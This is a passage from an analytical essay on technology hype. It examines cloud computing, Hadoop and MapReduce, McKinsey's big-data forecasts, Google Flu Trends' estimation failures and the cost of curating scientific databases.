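Dataconomy's *Big Data and Cloud hit Trough of Disillusionment* (2014) mentions a separate Gartner forecast that by 2016, 60% of enterprises would regard the cloud as so normal that it would no longer be a significant factor in their investment decisions. This forecast also fits badly with disillusionment. Some of what looked like disappointment may have been companies getting used to the cloud.

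Forecast growth in spending was also modest compared with the earlier attempts. *Market-Oriented Cloud Computing and the Cloudbus Toolkit* (Buyya, Pandey and Vecchiola, 2012) cites an IDC forecast that worldwide spending on cloud services would rise from $16 billion in 2008 to $42 billion in 2012. That is about 27% a year, compared with 163% in Business Week's forecast for time-sharing and 89% in IDC's for ASPs. A larger market has less room to multiply, but forecasts for it are also easier to meet.

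According to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, cloud computing rose in a fairly straight line "with no euphoria and no bust". The claim that there was no bust holds up better than the claim that there was no euphoria. There was plenty of euphoria among suppliers, though it is less clear how many buyers shared it. In September 2008 Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle, complained that "we've redefined Cloud Computing to include everything that we already do". In the same month Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, called it "a marketing hype campaign". In 2011 Gartner's analysts found that nearly every supplier who briefed them had a cloud strategy but few could show what was cloud-centred about it, according to Software Strategies Blog (2011).

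Attention to cloud computing seems to have levelled off rather than crashed. Barua (2021), in *Data science and Machine learning in the Clouds*, interprets Google Trends data as showing a wave of interest between 2008 and 2013 and fairly constant interest afterwards. Jain's graph shows some decline by September 2013.

The Economist counted hype cycles using Gartner's charts, which show a peak and a trough for cloud computing. By that measure cloud computing followed the cycle, but by number of customers it was an exception. If time-sharing and ASPs were early versions of the same technology, it also went through two real busts before Amazon began renting out servers.

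### Outages, lock-in and bills

The obstacle that Armbrust and colleagues ranked first had already caused trouble when they wrote. Amazon's storage service failed for two hours in February 2008 and for another six to eight in July, when a single-bit error spread through the system. Together, the two failures took up only about 0.1% of the year. Armbrust and colleagues say that few companies' own systems are as reliable, which is plausible, but they give no figures. A failure at Amazon is more likely to make the news than a breakdown at a single company because it affects many customers on the same day. Gartner's analysts treated an Amazon outage in April 2011 as a turning point on the hype cycle.

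Customers could protect themselves by using more than one provider, which Armbrust and colleagues considered the only plausible way to get very high availability. But each provider had its own interfaces, so customers couldn't easily move their programs and data between providers.

The danger was greater for customers who didn't know whom they depended on. The Linkup, an online storage service with 20,000 users, kept their files with another company, Nirvanix. The Linkup shut down in August 2008 after losing access to as much as 45% of its customers' data, and the two companies blamed each other. Pandesic's customers had been in a similar position eight years earlier. The chief executive of one, Citystuff.com, said he had never thought to ask for a contract that gave him a copy of the software if Pandesic closed.

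Paying by the hour also makes bills harder to predict. If a company owns 500 servers and gets more visitors than they can handle, its website slows down or turns people away. A company that rents can keep the site running, but it has to pay for the extra servers whether or not the visitors bring in any money. Armbrust and colleagues calculate that if criminals flooded a site with fake traffic, the victim could absorb the attack by renting 1,000 more servers for $460 an hour, including the extra network traffic. They present this as an advantage, because the attack would have to last 32 hours before it cost the victim more than it cost the attacker, but the victim would still have to pay a bill it hadn't planned for.

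Greenberger expected one or two giant firms to dominate the information utility if private companies ran it. Armbrust and colleagues thought cloud computing might likewise end up with a handful of providers, just as a few factories make chips for many companies that only design them. Concentration is hard to avoid because the low costs come from very large data centres, which few companies can afford to build. It also makes lock-in more serious, because a customer unhappy with a price rise has few other providers to switch to.

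### Going back to owned machines

As a company grows, buying servers can become a better choice than renting them. A start-up doesn't know whether it will need 50 servers or 3,500, so it makes sense to pay extra for the flexibility of renting. Ten years later, it may know its demand quite well. If its average demand has risen from 20% of its peak to 80%, the break-even rental price has fallen from five times the cost of owning to 1.25 times, and the company may save money by buying.

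The software company 37signals announced in 2022 that it was leaving the cloud. Its co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson argued that renting computers was mostly a bad deal for a medium-sized company with stable growth. Unlike many cloud customers, 37signals already had people who knew how to run servers.

Companies also have good arguments for staying in the cloud. Amazon's storage prices fell by 20% and its network prices by 50% in the two and a half years before the Berkeley paper, and existing customers got the lower prices without buying anything new. A company that owns its equipment has to buy replacements to benefit from newer technology. If it buys a $2,100 server to last three years and scraps it after one, it has wasted $1,400. A company that leaves the cloud also has to pay for the move, and it takes back the risk of misjudging its future demand.

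European adoption has risen since 2014, so more companies started using the cloud than left it altogether. The adoption figures don't show how common partial moves off the cloud are, because a company that moved all its servers back in-house but kept its email in the cloud would still count as a user.

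## Big data and the Hadoop companies

Unlike cloud computing, big data lost its name as it spread. Gartner dropped the term from its main chart in 2015, and two years later it wrote off Hadoop, the software that many companies had bought to deal with big data. Whether big data succeeded depends on whether it is judged by the term, by Hadoop or by the work Hadoop did, much of which continues with newer software and under other names.

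### Counting words on many machines

By 2004 the web pages behind Google's search index took up more than 20 terabytes. Google had thousands of cheap PCs to process them, but a programmer who wanted to use hundreds at once had to write a lot of extra code to divide up the work and handle breakdowns. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) described a system that did this automatically, so the programmer only had to write two functions, map and reduce.

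MapReduce ran on the same machines that stored its data. Google's file system cut each file into 64-megabyte blocks and usually kept three copies of each block on different machines. Because network capacity was scarce, a controlling program tried to assign each task to a machine that already had the right block on its disk.

Suppose three machines each hold a short document, and someone wants to know how often each word appears. The map function reads a document and outputs every word with a 1 beside it.

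| Machine | Document | Output of the map function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | big data is big | big 1, data 1, is 1, big 1 |
| 2 | data is cheap | data 1, is 1, cheap 1 |
| 3 | big is not cheap | big 1, is 1, not 1, cheap 1 |

Two more machines then collect the results. Machine 4 fetches the words that begin with A to H, and machine 5 fetches the rest. (Google used a formula that spread the words more evenly.) Each machine sorts its words so that identical ones are next to each other, and the reduce function adds up the 1s. Machine 4 counts 3 for "big", 2 for "cheap" and 2 for "data", while machine 5 counts 3 for "is" and 1 for "not". The totals add up to 11, the number of words in the three documents.

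The same two functions work for three documents or three billion, and they keep working when machines fail. In August 2004 the average job at Google ran on 157 machines for about ten and a half minutes, and 1.2 of those machines failed. The controlling program gave the lost work to another machine. When Dean and Ghemawat killed 200 of the 1,746 programs sorting a terabyte of data in a test, the job took only 5% longer.

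Programmers at Google quickly adopted MapReduce. One part of the search-indexing code shrank from about 3,800 lines to 700 when it was rewritten to use MapReduce. Google later reported running an average of 100,000 MapReduce jobs a day, processing more than 20 petabytes of data, according to High Scalability's *Paper*.

Hadoop was a free version of the same system. Yahoo began developing it in 2005, and three start-ups, Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR, later sold it to other companies with support and extra features.

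### Why ordinary questions took so long

Most companies didn't need to index the web. They wanted to know things like how many customers in Lyon had bought something last month, and they already had databases that could tell them. A database user asks for a result in SQL, the standard query language, and the software works out how to get it. If the words in the example above were already in a database table, one line would count them:

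`SELECT word, COUNT(*) FROM words GROUP BY word`

A Hadoop user had to write a program instead. *MapReduce: A major step backwards*, an early attack by the database researchers David DeWitt and Michael Stonebraker, compared this to going back to assembly language, the laborious code that programmers used before modern languages.

Hadoop also had no built-in indexes, so it usually had to read the whole dataset for every query. Suppose a company spreads a terabyte over 100 machines, with 10 gigabytes on each, and each disk reads 74 megabytes a second. Reading the data takes 135 seconds for every query, even if the answer depends on a dozen records. A database with a suitable index can find those records almost directly.

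Hadoop also lost time by writing the output of the map step to disk before other machines fetched it. A large Google job might have 200,000 map tasks and 5,000 reduce tasks, which makes a billion separate bundles of results to track.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (Pavlo, Paulson and colleagues, 2009) compared Hadoop with two databases on the same 100 machines. The databases were 3.1 to 6.5 times faster on a variety of analytical tasks. Hadoop needed 10 to 25 seconds to get all its map tasks running at full speed, which greatly slowed short jobs. On a simple text search through a terabyte of data, where the start-up time mattered less, Hadoop took about as long as one database and more than twice as long as the other, Vertica.

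Stonebraker was one of the researchers and had co-founded the company that made Vertica, so he was hardly neutral. But Pavlo and colleagues also reported that Hadoop loaded data much faster and could recover from a failure halfway through a job, whereas the databases had to restart the whole query.

That recovery mattered more for larger jobs. Google's figures for August 2004 work out to about 0.45 failures per machine per day. At that rate, a two-minute query on 100 machines would fail about once in 16 runs, and rerunning it would take another two minutes. A 15-minute job on 1,700 machines would have about eight failures per run, so it might never finish without a way to recover.

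Few companies had jobs that big. Pavlo and colleagues pointed out that eBay was managing about 2.4 petabytes in a database on just 72 machines, and that few data sets came close to one petabyte. This is a more serious objection to Hadoop than the speed test, because engineers could make Hadoop faster, but its customers still wouldn't have data on Google's scale.

Hadoop still had its uses. *MapReduce and Parallel DBMSs*, by Stonebraker, Abadi and colleagues, later argued that MapReduce suited the job of extracting raw data, converting it and loading it into a database. Google's engineers replied that a carefully built MapReduce system could be as fast as a database, and that it saved users from organising their data before querying it. That is a real advantage for a job that will run only once.

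In 2010 Google itself announced that it was taking its web index off MapReduce because it wanted to update the index continuously, and MapReduce could only process data in large batches. Google announced in 2014 that it had stopped using MapReduce altogether, according to Stonebraker and Pavlo's *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around*. Many companies were therefore buying a copy of Google's system after Google had started to replace it.

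### The end of theory

Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired magazine, argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that big data would soon let scientists do without theories. Scientists had needed theories because two things can rise and fall together by coincidence, so a correlation means little until someone can explain it. With petabytes of data, Anderson wrote, "Correlation is enough." His example was Google, which successfully identified better web pages by counting the links to each one, without knowing why they were better.

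Anderson's best scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species. Anderson admitted that Venter could say almost nothing about them except that their DNA matched nothing on record. But Venter still needed a theory, because unfamiliar DNA is evidence of a new species only to someone who already believes that different species have different DNA.

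Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply published three days later, called Anderson's essay "a new low point" for Wired's accuracy about technology. That was harsh, because Anderson was right about an important class of problems. For example, a search engine only has to predict which page a user will want, not explain why, and it can check its predictions millions of times a day.

A hospital choosing between two drugs has a different problem. If doctors give the stronger drug to sicker patients, more of the patients who take it will die, even if it is the better drug. With records from ten million patients instead of ten thousand, the hospital could measure that misleading correlation more precisely but not correct it.

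Searching without a hypothesis also produces many false leads. A set of 1,000 unrelated measurements contains 499,500 pairs. If a researcher accepts any correlation that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, about 25,000 pairs will pass. The researcher then needs either fresh data or a theory about which correlations make sense.

Later critics mostly made more modest points. *Big Data Analytics = Machine Learning + Cloud Computing* (Wu, Buyya and Ramamohanarao, 2016) cites danah boyd's argument that the right amount of data depends on the question, and that a small set is sometimes best. It also cites the failure of Google Flu Trends, which tried to track influenza from people's searches.

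### McKinsey's forecasts and its own audit

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, made more specific promises in 2011. Spittaels (2020) sets out the main ones in a McKinsey presentation.

| Field | What big data could bring |
|---|---|
| US health care | $300 billion a year, and about 0.7% annual productivity growth |
| European public administration | €250 billion a year, and about 0.5% annual productivity growth |
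| Personal location data, worldwide | more than $100 billion in revenue for service providers, and up to $700 billion in value for users |
| US retail | an increase of more than 60% in net margins |
| Manufacturing | up to 50% off the cost of product development and assembly, and up to 7% less working capital |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be added up. Some would also be very hard to check. Most of the value of location data was supposed to go to users, for example through less time spent lost or in traffic, which company accounts don't record. The retail forecast is smaller than it sounds, because a shop that keeps $3 of every $100 in sales would keep $4.80 after a 60% increase. If its competitors bought the same software, it might have to pass much of the extra $1.80 on to customers in lower prices.

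In 2016, McKinsey revisited its earlier forecasts in *The Age of Analytics*. It judged that location data had come closest to its potential, followed by US retail and then manufacturing. European government and American health care had made the least progress. Most of the predicted value had not yet been realized in any area except location data.

McKinsey's reasons were that companies and public agencies kept their data in separate departments and old systems that couldn't share it, and that they couldn't find enough analysts. Some managers in manufacturing doubted that the investment would pay off. In health care, doctors wanted proof that a new tool helped patients, and hospitals' systems didn't work well together. These problems had little to do with computing power. Location data faced fewer of them because a phone collects the data in a standard form and the user benefits straight away.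 Its main obstacle was that many people still had no smartphone with GPS.

Forecasters rarely publish this kind of check, and the ranking of the five fields is plausible. But the audit assumes that the 2011 estimates of the potential were right. Suppose American health care had gained $30 billion a year by 2016, or 10% of the $300 billion McKinsey had forecast. If the potential had only ever been $60 billion, hospitals had already captured half of it, and the forecast was five times too high. McKinsey's method can't distinguish an inflated forecast from value that customers have not captured yet. It counts any shortfall as uncaptured value, which suits McKinsey because it advises those customers on how to capture it.

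The audit also had no comparison group. A retailer whose margins rose between 2011 and 2016 may have gained from better data analysis or just from the recovery after the financial crisis. McKinsey's figures are informed estimates of realised value, not measurements.

### Gartner retires the label

Lawson (2014) reports in *Gartner Hype Cycle Predicts on Data Science, Predictive Analytics, Connected Home* that big data reached the peak of Gartner's curve in 2012, was still near it in 2013, and was falling towards the trough by August 2014. Lawson suggested that it fell because MapReduce was complicated and few people knew how to use it.

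Gartner dropped big data from its hype cycle chart in August 2015. Betsy Burton, the analyst responsible, said that big data had passed the peak quickly and "has become prevalent in our lives across many hype cycles". She no longer considered it an emerging technology, as BigDATAwire's *Why Gartner Dropped Big Data Off the Hype Curve* (2015) reported.

Burton's explanation implies that big data had succeeded, but becoming routine in three years would have been exceptionally fast, since Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for a normal technology. Gartner also never showed big data climbing out of the trough. Burton was shortening the list at the time, from 44 technologies to 37, and she also removed data science, which had been approaching the peak only a year earlier. Data science can hardly have become routine in that time, so some of the removals were probably made just to shorten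 the list.

Searches for the term also held steady. Business Over Broadway's *The Hype of Big Data Revisited* found that Google searches for "big data" levelled off in 2015, ending the year about where they had started, while searches for "machine learning" and "data science" were rising. This looks more like people changing their vocabulary than losing interest. Gartner (2015) likewise dropped big data from its chart and listed machine learning and "citizen data science".

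The term "big data" was easy to replace because it never had a settled meaning. The best-known definition, from 2001, describes data by its volume, velocity and variety. Other people added more words beginning with V, and Wu and colleagues found lists with as many as 11. They also describe seven types of definition, one of which treats big data as a new name for analysis that companies were already doing. By that definition, a company could have run the same sales reports for 15 years and changed their label from "business intelligence" to "big data" to "machine learning".

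Suppliers changed their labels too. By October 2018, Cloudera's law firm, Fenwick, was describing its client as a leading provider of a platform for "machine learning and analytics". A few months later, Cloudera's slogan was "From the edge to AI".

Both explanations are partly right. Companies kept analysing large amounts of data, but many stopped calling it big data. This makes adoption hard to measure over time. A survey that used the term "big data" in 2013 and "AI" in 2018 could have counted some of the same projects under both names, and so shown one technology declining and another rising.

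Neither explanation applies to Hadoop. Gartner (2017) declared the packaged versions of Hadoop "obsolete before reaching the Plateau of Productivity", and blamed their complexity and "questionable usefulness". That was a failure by Gartner's own definition. Two years earlier, Burton had called the wider field a success.

### Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR

Investors had started to doubt the Hadoop companies before Gartner did. In 2014 the chipmaker Intel bought a large stake in Cloudera. Three years later, Cloudera went public at a much lower valuation than the one at which Intel had invested.

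In October 2018 Cloudera and Hortonworks agreed to an all-stock merger. When the deal closed on 3 January 2019, Hortonworks shareholders received 1.305 Cloudera shares for each of their own (Cloudera, 2019). According to Fenwick, the two companies were worth $5.2 billion together, and Cloudera's shareholders would own about 60% of the merged company. This implies that Cloudera was worth about $3.1 billion and Hortonworks about $2.1 billion.

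Before their merger, Cloudera and Hortonworks had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars to build and sell largely similar software, according to BigDATAwire's *Merger with Hortonworks Complete, Cloudera Looks to Future* (2019). Fortune (2018) opened its report with "Remember big data?" and took the merger as a sign that the field was now an ordinary part of the software industry.

Stonebraker and Pavlo give a bleaker account, in which the market for Hadoop "cratered" in the 2010s and left all three suppliers without a viable product. That seems too strong for Cloudera and Hortonworks, which had half a billion dollars in cash and no debt after the merger. More than half of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, were Hortonworks customers. But the suppliers were clearly moving away from MapReduce. Cloudera built an SQL database called Impala that used Hadoop's storage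 but bypassed its processing system, and MapR did much the same with Drill.

Most customers had never relied entirely on Hadoop. After a decade of predictions that Hadoop would make databases obsolete, *Cloudera And Hortonworks Merger*, by the research firm Forrester, estimated that 7% of organisations had completely moved their data warehouses, the databases they use for reporting, to big data platforms. This is a strict measure, since it excludes the many companies that used both systems side by side. Forrester, which thought the merger was good for everyone, presented the figure as room to grow.

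MapR did worst of the three. In 2019 it warned that it might have to close, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought its business a few months later. Two private equity firms took Cloudera off the stock market in 2021.

### Why the stored data went unused

Hadoop's suppliers told companies that storage was cheap enough to keep all their raw data in one place, later known as a data lake, and decide afterwards what to do with it. Hadoop accepted any file, whereas a database requires users to describe the data before they load it, including what each column contains and which values it allows.

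This postponed the work without reducing it. Suppose a shop saves each sale as a line of text, with the price as the fourth item. In 2012 a programmer changes the tills so that the price includes tax, and allows for the change in a map function. Three years later an analyst who doesn't know about the change adds up the fourth item and finds a jump in sales that never happened. A database can store a description of each column where everyone can see it, but here the only record of the change is in the programmer's map function.

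Pavlo and colleagues had described this problem in 2009. They thought MapReduce was flexible enough for someone working alone, but that it caused trouble as soon as people shared data. A second programmer would have to work out the structure of the files from the first programmer's code, and nothing would stop anyone from adding bad data, such as a negative salary. A company could therefore fill a data lake easily, but to use the data it had to do all the describing and cleaning it had skipped.

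Companies also bought Hadoop clusters before they knew what they wanted from them. Stonebraker and Pavlo write that many spent a lot of money on the clusters and then found little interest in what they could do. Developers at these companies struggled to fit ordinary applications into a map step and a reduce step. Both men have spent their careers on databases, and Stonebraker had been criticizing MapReduce for years, but Gartner, which had no rival product to defend, gave similar reasons in 2017.

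### Cloud storage and the return of SQL

Hadoop kept data and processors in the same machines, which made sense when networks were slow. It also meant that a company couldn't buy more of one without the other. Suppose a company has 100 machines with 10 terabytes of disk each. Hadoop keeps three copies of everything, so the machines hold about 333 terabytes of data. If the data doubles, the company has to buy another 100 machines, including their processors, even if its analysts aren't asking any more questions.

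Cloud providers sold storage and processing separately, so a customer could keep its files in cheap online storage and rent processors only while a query was running. Faster networks made it practical to move the data to the processors. Gartner noted in 2017 that companies were turning to these services, and that tools for running SQL queries directly on files in cloud storage had just appeared. It expected the tools to reach the plateau within two to five years.

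SQL came back on Hadoop as well. Facebook built Hive so that its staff could write something close to SQL, which Hive turned into MapReduce jobs. It later built Presto to replace Hive. Spark, which began as a better version of MapReduce, added SQL too. People found MapReduce useful for spreading work over many machines, but most didn't want to program it by hand.

### What is left in 2026

Very little new work uses MapReduce. *MapReduce* (2024), a University of Washington computer science lecture, calls the technology obsolete and names Spark and Snowflake, a cloud database, as its successors. Some companies still run old Hadoop clusters because moving their data is expensive and risky. Cloudera is still in business and now promotes its products for use with AI.

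Several of Hadoop's ideas have been more successful than Hadoop itself. Modern cloud databases divide queries among many machines and recover from failures using methods partly derived from MapReduce. Companies still keep data lakes, but they now usually store the files in open formats that different programs can read. Apache Iceberg, for example, adds a layer that lets several query systems treat a collection of files as one database table. This solves part of the problem with the shop's sales files, since the description of the columns now stays with the data, but someone still has to record whether the price includes tax.

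The largest rewards went to later companies. Around the start of 2025, the analyst firm RedMonk put Snowflake's value at over $55 billion and Databricks, which the creators of Spark founded, at $62 billion. Together they were worth more than 20 times as much as Cloudera and Hortonworks when those two agreed to merge. These valuations also reflect expectations, and Databricks' figure came from a private funding round rather than the stock market. But an investor who correctly predicted in 2012 that companies would pay heavily to store and analyse their data could still have lost money by buying shares in the leading suppliers of the time.

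## Data quality and the cost of curation

The systems that replaced Hadoop made data cheaper to store and easier to query, but they didn't make it more accurate. Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of abundant data producing inaccurate estimates. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches, and it soon became a favourite example of what big data could do. It then missed the start of a pandemic and overestimated flu for most of two years. Google closed it in 2015.

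### How Google chose 45 searches

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already had good figures on flu. Nearly 3,000 healthcare providers report each week how many of their patients have a fever together with a cough or a sore throat. After a delay of one to two weeks, the CDC publishes these patients' share of all visits. Google wanted to estimate the same share within about a day.

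Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States between 2003 and 2008. They calculated each one's share of all searches, week by week and region by region, and fitted a simple model to it:

logit(I) = a × logit(Q) + e

I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the search's share of all searches, a is a number fitted to the data, and e is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%. If a is 1 and both shares are small, twice as many flu searches mean about twice as many flu patients.

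With nine regions, this came to 450 million models, which Google fitted on hundreds of machines using MapReduce. Each region had 128 weeks of official figures. Google fitted each model to 96 of those weeks and tested its estimates for the other 32, rotating the weeks until each had been used for testing. It then ranked the searches by their average correlation with the official figures, where 1 means that two series rise and fall exactly together.

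The engineers then summed the highest-ranking searches, adding one at a time, and got the best estimates with 45. The software had no information about what any search meant, yet all 45 had some connection with flu, such as cold remedies or pneumonia. Of the next 55 searches, 19 had no connection with flu, including one about high school basketball, which Americans play in the flu season. The estimates became much worse when the engineers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

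The finished model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the figures it was fitted to, and 0.97 with figures from 42 later weeks that Google had kept aside.

A search for basketball can rank so high because of overfitting, which happens when a model learns patterns in its examples that don't hold elsewhere. The risk grows with the number of candidates, as it does whenever people look for correlations without a hypothesis. If 50 million people each tossed a coin every week for 20 weeks to predict whether flu would rise or fall, about 48 of them would be right every time, but in the 21st week about half of those 48 would be wrong.

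Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against this kind of luck by requiring a good fit in nine regions and holding back the last 42 weeks of data for testing. But all the data, including the test weeks, contained only ordinary seasonal flu, so a search that people made more often in cold weather for some other reason could pass every test. Critics have said that Google's engineers removed the basketball searches by hand. Ginsberg and colleagues describe an automatic cut-off, but a cut-off that excludes basketball doesn't guarantee that the 45 searches above it will track flu outside winter.

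### The failures of 2009 and 2012

Swine flu, a new strain, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, by a team from Google and the CDC (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), reports that the model's correlation with the official figures from March to August was only 0.29, even with two weeks of exceptionally heavy news coverage left out. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had made up 48% of the model's search volume, and during the pandemic people made fewer of them than past patterns implied.

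In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 searches, mostly about flu symptoms. The new model had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave of the pandemic. But Google had built it using data from that wave, so the result doesn't show that the model would have detected the outbreak at the time.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with official figures separately for the period in which Google fitted each model and the period after it. For the original model, the national R², the share of the variation in the official figures that the estimates account for, fell from 0.91 to 0.64. In New York it fell from 0.89 to 0.03, although that comparison set an estimate for the whole state against figures for the city.

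The second model erred in the opposite direction. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's national estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the official figure had peaked three weeks earlier at 6.1%. In some weeks Google's estimate was more than double the official one. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) recount in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

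Even so, Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 within the 2012–13 season. If the official figures are 2%, 3% and 4% and the estimates are 4%, 6% and 8%, the correlation is perfect although every estimate is double the official figure. Google's 0.97 was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because a hospital deciding how many staff it needs has to know the level of flu, and correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates get that right.

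Changes to Google's search engine probably caused part of the error in Google Flu Trends. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. If 1,000 people with flu each search once for its symptoms, and half then click on a suggested search for flu treatments, Google records 1,500 flu searches from 1,000 patients. If the estimate is proportional to the number of flu searches, it rises by about half.

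Google's engineers reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone. They were trying to improve a commercial product and had no particular reason to keep flu searches comparable from one year to the next.

Another explanation is that alarming news reports made healthy people search for flu, a risk that Ginsberg and colleagues had mentioned at the start. This may well have added to the error in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't easily explain overestimates that began in August 2011. Google never published the full list of searches, so outsiders couldn't work out how much each cause contributed.

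### Combining searches with official figures

Google's estimates were also less accurate than simply assuming that this week's flu level is the same as last week's. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested this rule on every week from March 2007 to August 2015. Its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google.

This comparison slightly favors the simple rule because it uses the CDC's final figures. Some clinics report late, so the CDC revises its first figures over the following weeks. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the first figures instead, the error was 0.27 for the simple rule and 0.42 for Google, a smaller gap than with the final figures.

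The searches still contained useful information. In one test on figures up to 2013, a model that used only delayed official data and the time of year had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google's estimates. Adding those estimates to the model reduced its error to 0.232. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) likewise found that adding Google's data to a model based on past flu levels reduced its error by between 16.0% and 52.7%.

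Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that learns afresh every week from the previous two years. It uses individual searches rather than a single total, so it can drop one that has stopped working. On average it kept only 14 of 100. The table gives each method's typical error as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's official figure. (It is the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily.)

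| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating last week's official figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Official figures for the past three weeks | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| The same figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Adding Google Flu Trends to the official figures made estimates slightly better over the whole period but slightly worse in 2012–13, so adding a second source doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues' model did much better in both columns. Some of that gain came from the previous year's official figures, which reflect the usual course of a flu season, rather than from searches. They tested the model on past seasons, when nobody was relying on its estimates, and warned that further changes to the search engine would affect it too.

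Kandula and Shaman (2019) make the strongest defence of Google's data in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They corrected each estimate using Google's and the CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures and would have been available about six days earlier. But *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* reports that the benefits are limited for a forecaster who already has a good model.

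Google's flu team came to a similar view. It worked with outside researchers to add past official figures to the search data, as described in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, August 2015). Google stopped publishing its flu estimates the same month and gave no reason.

All of these improved models depend on nearly 3,000 healthcare providers counting patients every week, and on someone adjusting the model. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google would update its model every year, but after the 2009 revision the American model didn't change until August 2013.

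### The price of one article

Curation is the work of keeping data usable, which includes selecting, cleaning, labelling, documenting and updating it. Few organisations publish what this costs. Biologists are an exception, because they have long paid specialists to read scientific articles and enter the findings in shared databases.

In *How much does curation cost?*, Karp (2016) calculated the cost of curating EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*. Over five years the project spent $2.1 million on curation and added 9,606 articles, or $219 per article. The work is fairly complicated, since curators write short reviews of genes and fill in as many as 350 kinds of database field. Some curators work in Mexico and Australia, and Karp estimates the cost would be about $320 per article if they all worked at an American university.

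Karp calculates that the $219 is 0.088% of a $250,000 research grant that produces one article. He notes that one five-minute coffee break in a scientist's ten-hour day uses nearly ten times as much of the grant. Karp had a reason to make the number look small, because his group maintains EcoCyc and he was replying to officials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) who had complained about the cost of databases. The $219 also leaves out software, quality checks and running the website. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that curation is too expensive for science as a whole.

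Curated databases are hard to fund because they need money every year, often from a single funder, whereas a grant pays for a piece of research once. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* reports that the NIH cut its grant for the EcoCyc database by 18% at the last renewal, and its grant for two related databases by 27%. *Biocuration with insufficient resources and fixed timelines* explains that EcoCyc's curators already have to choose which articles to read, because researchers publish faster than the curators can work.

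A simple formula for the yearly cost is:

Yearly cost = (new items × cost per item) + (old items × share that need correction × cost per correction)

EcoCyc added about 1,921 articles a year at $219 each, for a yearly cost of $421,000. By 2016 it cited 31,054 articles. If correcting an old entry costs as much as making a new one, the yearly cost depends heavily on how many old entries need correcting.

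| Share of old articles needing correction each year | Corrections | New articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $95,000 | $421,000 | $516,000 |
| 5% | $340,000 | $421,000 | $761,000 |
| 10% | $680,000 | $421,000 | $1,101,000 |

The 1.4% in the first row is EcoCyc's estimated curation error rate, not a yearly rate, so the row is only an illustration. Corrections cost as much as new articles once 6.2% of existing articles need correcting each year. EcoCyc is probably well below that level because bacterial genes change slowly, but a company's list of customers' addresses and job titles might be well above it.

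The second half of the formula also grows with the collection. If EcoCyc adds articles at the same pace for another ten years, it will have about 50,000, and correcting 1.4% of them will cost $154,000 a year instead of $95,000. A flat budget therefore pays for fewer new articles each year. The builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that ran on hand-written rules, had similar trouble with upkeep.

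The time needed to curate an item varies greatly with what the curator has to look for. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* describes how the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which collects findings about chemicals and health, processed a large batch of articles for the drug company Pfizer. Its curators normally spent about 20 minutes on an article, but in a test on 85 of Pfizer's they needed only 4.2, because the articles mostly linked chemicals to diseases rather than to genes. At that rate, the 88,000 articles they eventually covered would take about 6,200 hours instead of about 29,000. A curation budget based on another project's rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of about five.

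Asking volunteers to curate data has mostly disappointed. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission* describes the Genome Sequence Database, which built a tool for scientists to add their own notes. Few did, and that was one reason the database closed.

The benefits of curation are harder to measure than the costs. *Biocuration*, a 2018 overview of the field, cites a survey that found biological databases were worth more than 20 times what they cost to run. Such a figure depends on how people value time they would otherwise have spent searching through articles, so it's much less certain than Karp's $219.

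### Keeping a model working

A machine learning system needs upkeep even if nobody changes its code. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that teams build these systems quickly and then commonly face "massive ongoing maintenance costs". Technical debt is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The paper draws on engineering experience rather than financial accounts, so a company can't use it to work out how much to budget.

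Sculley and colleagues list several causes, and Google Flu Trends suffered from at least four of them:

- Data dependencies: the flu model needed search logs whose meaning changed whenever another team changed the search page.
- Hidden feedback loops: if Google suggests a search because it is popular, more people make it, and it looks more popular still.
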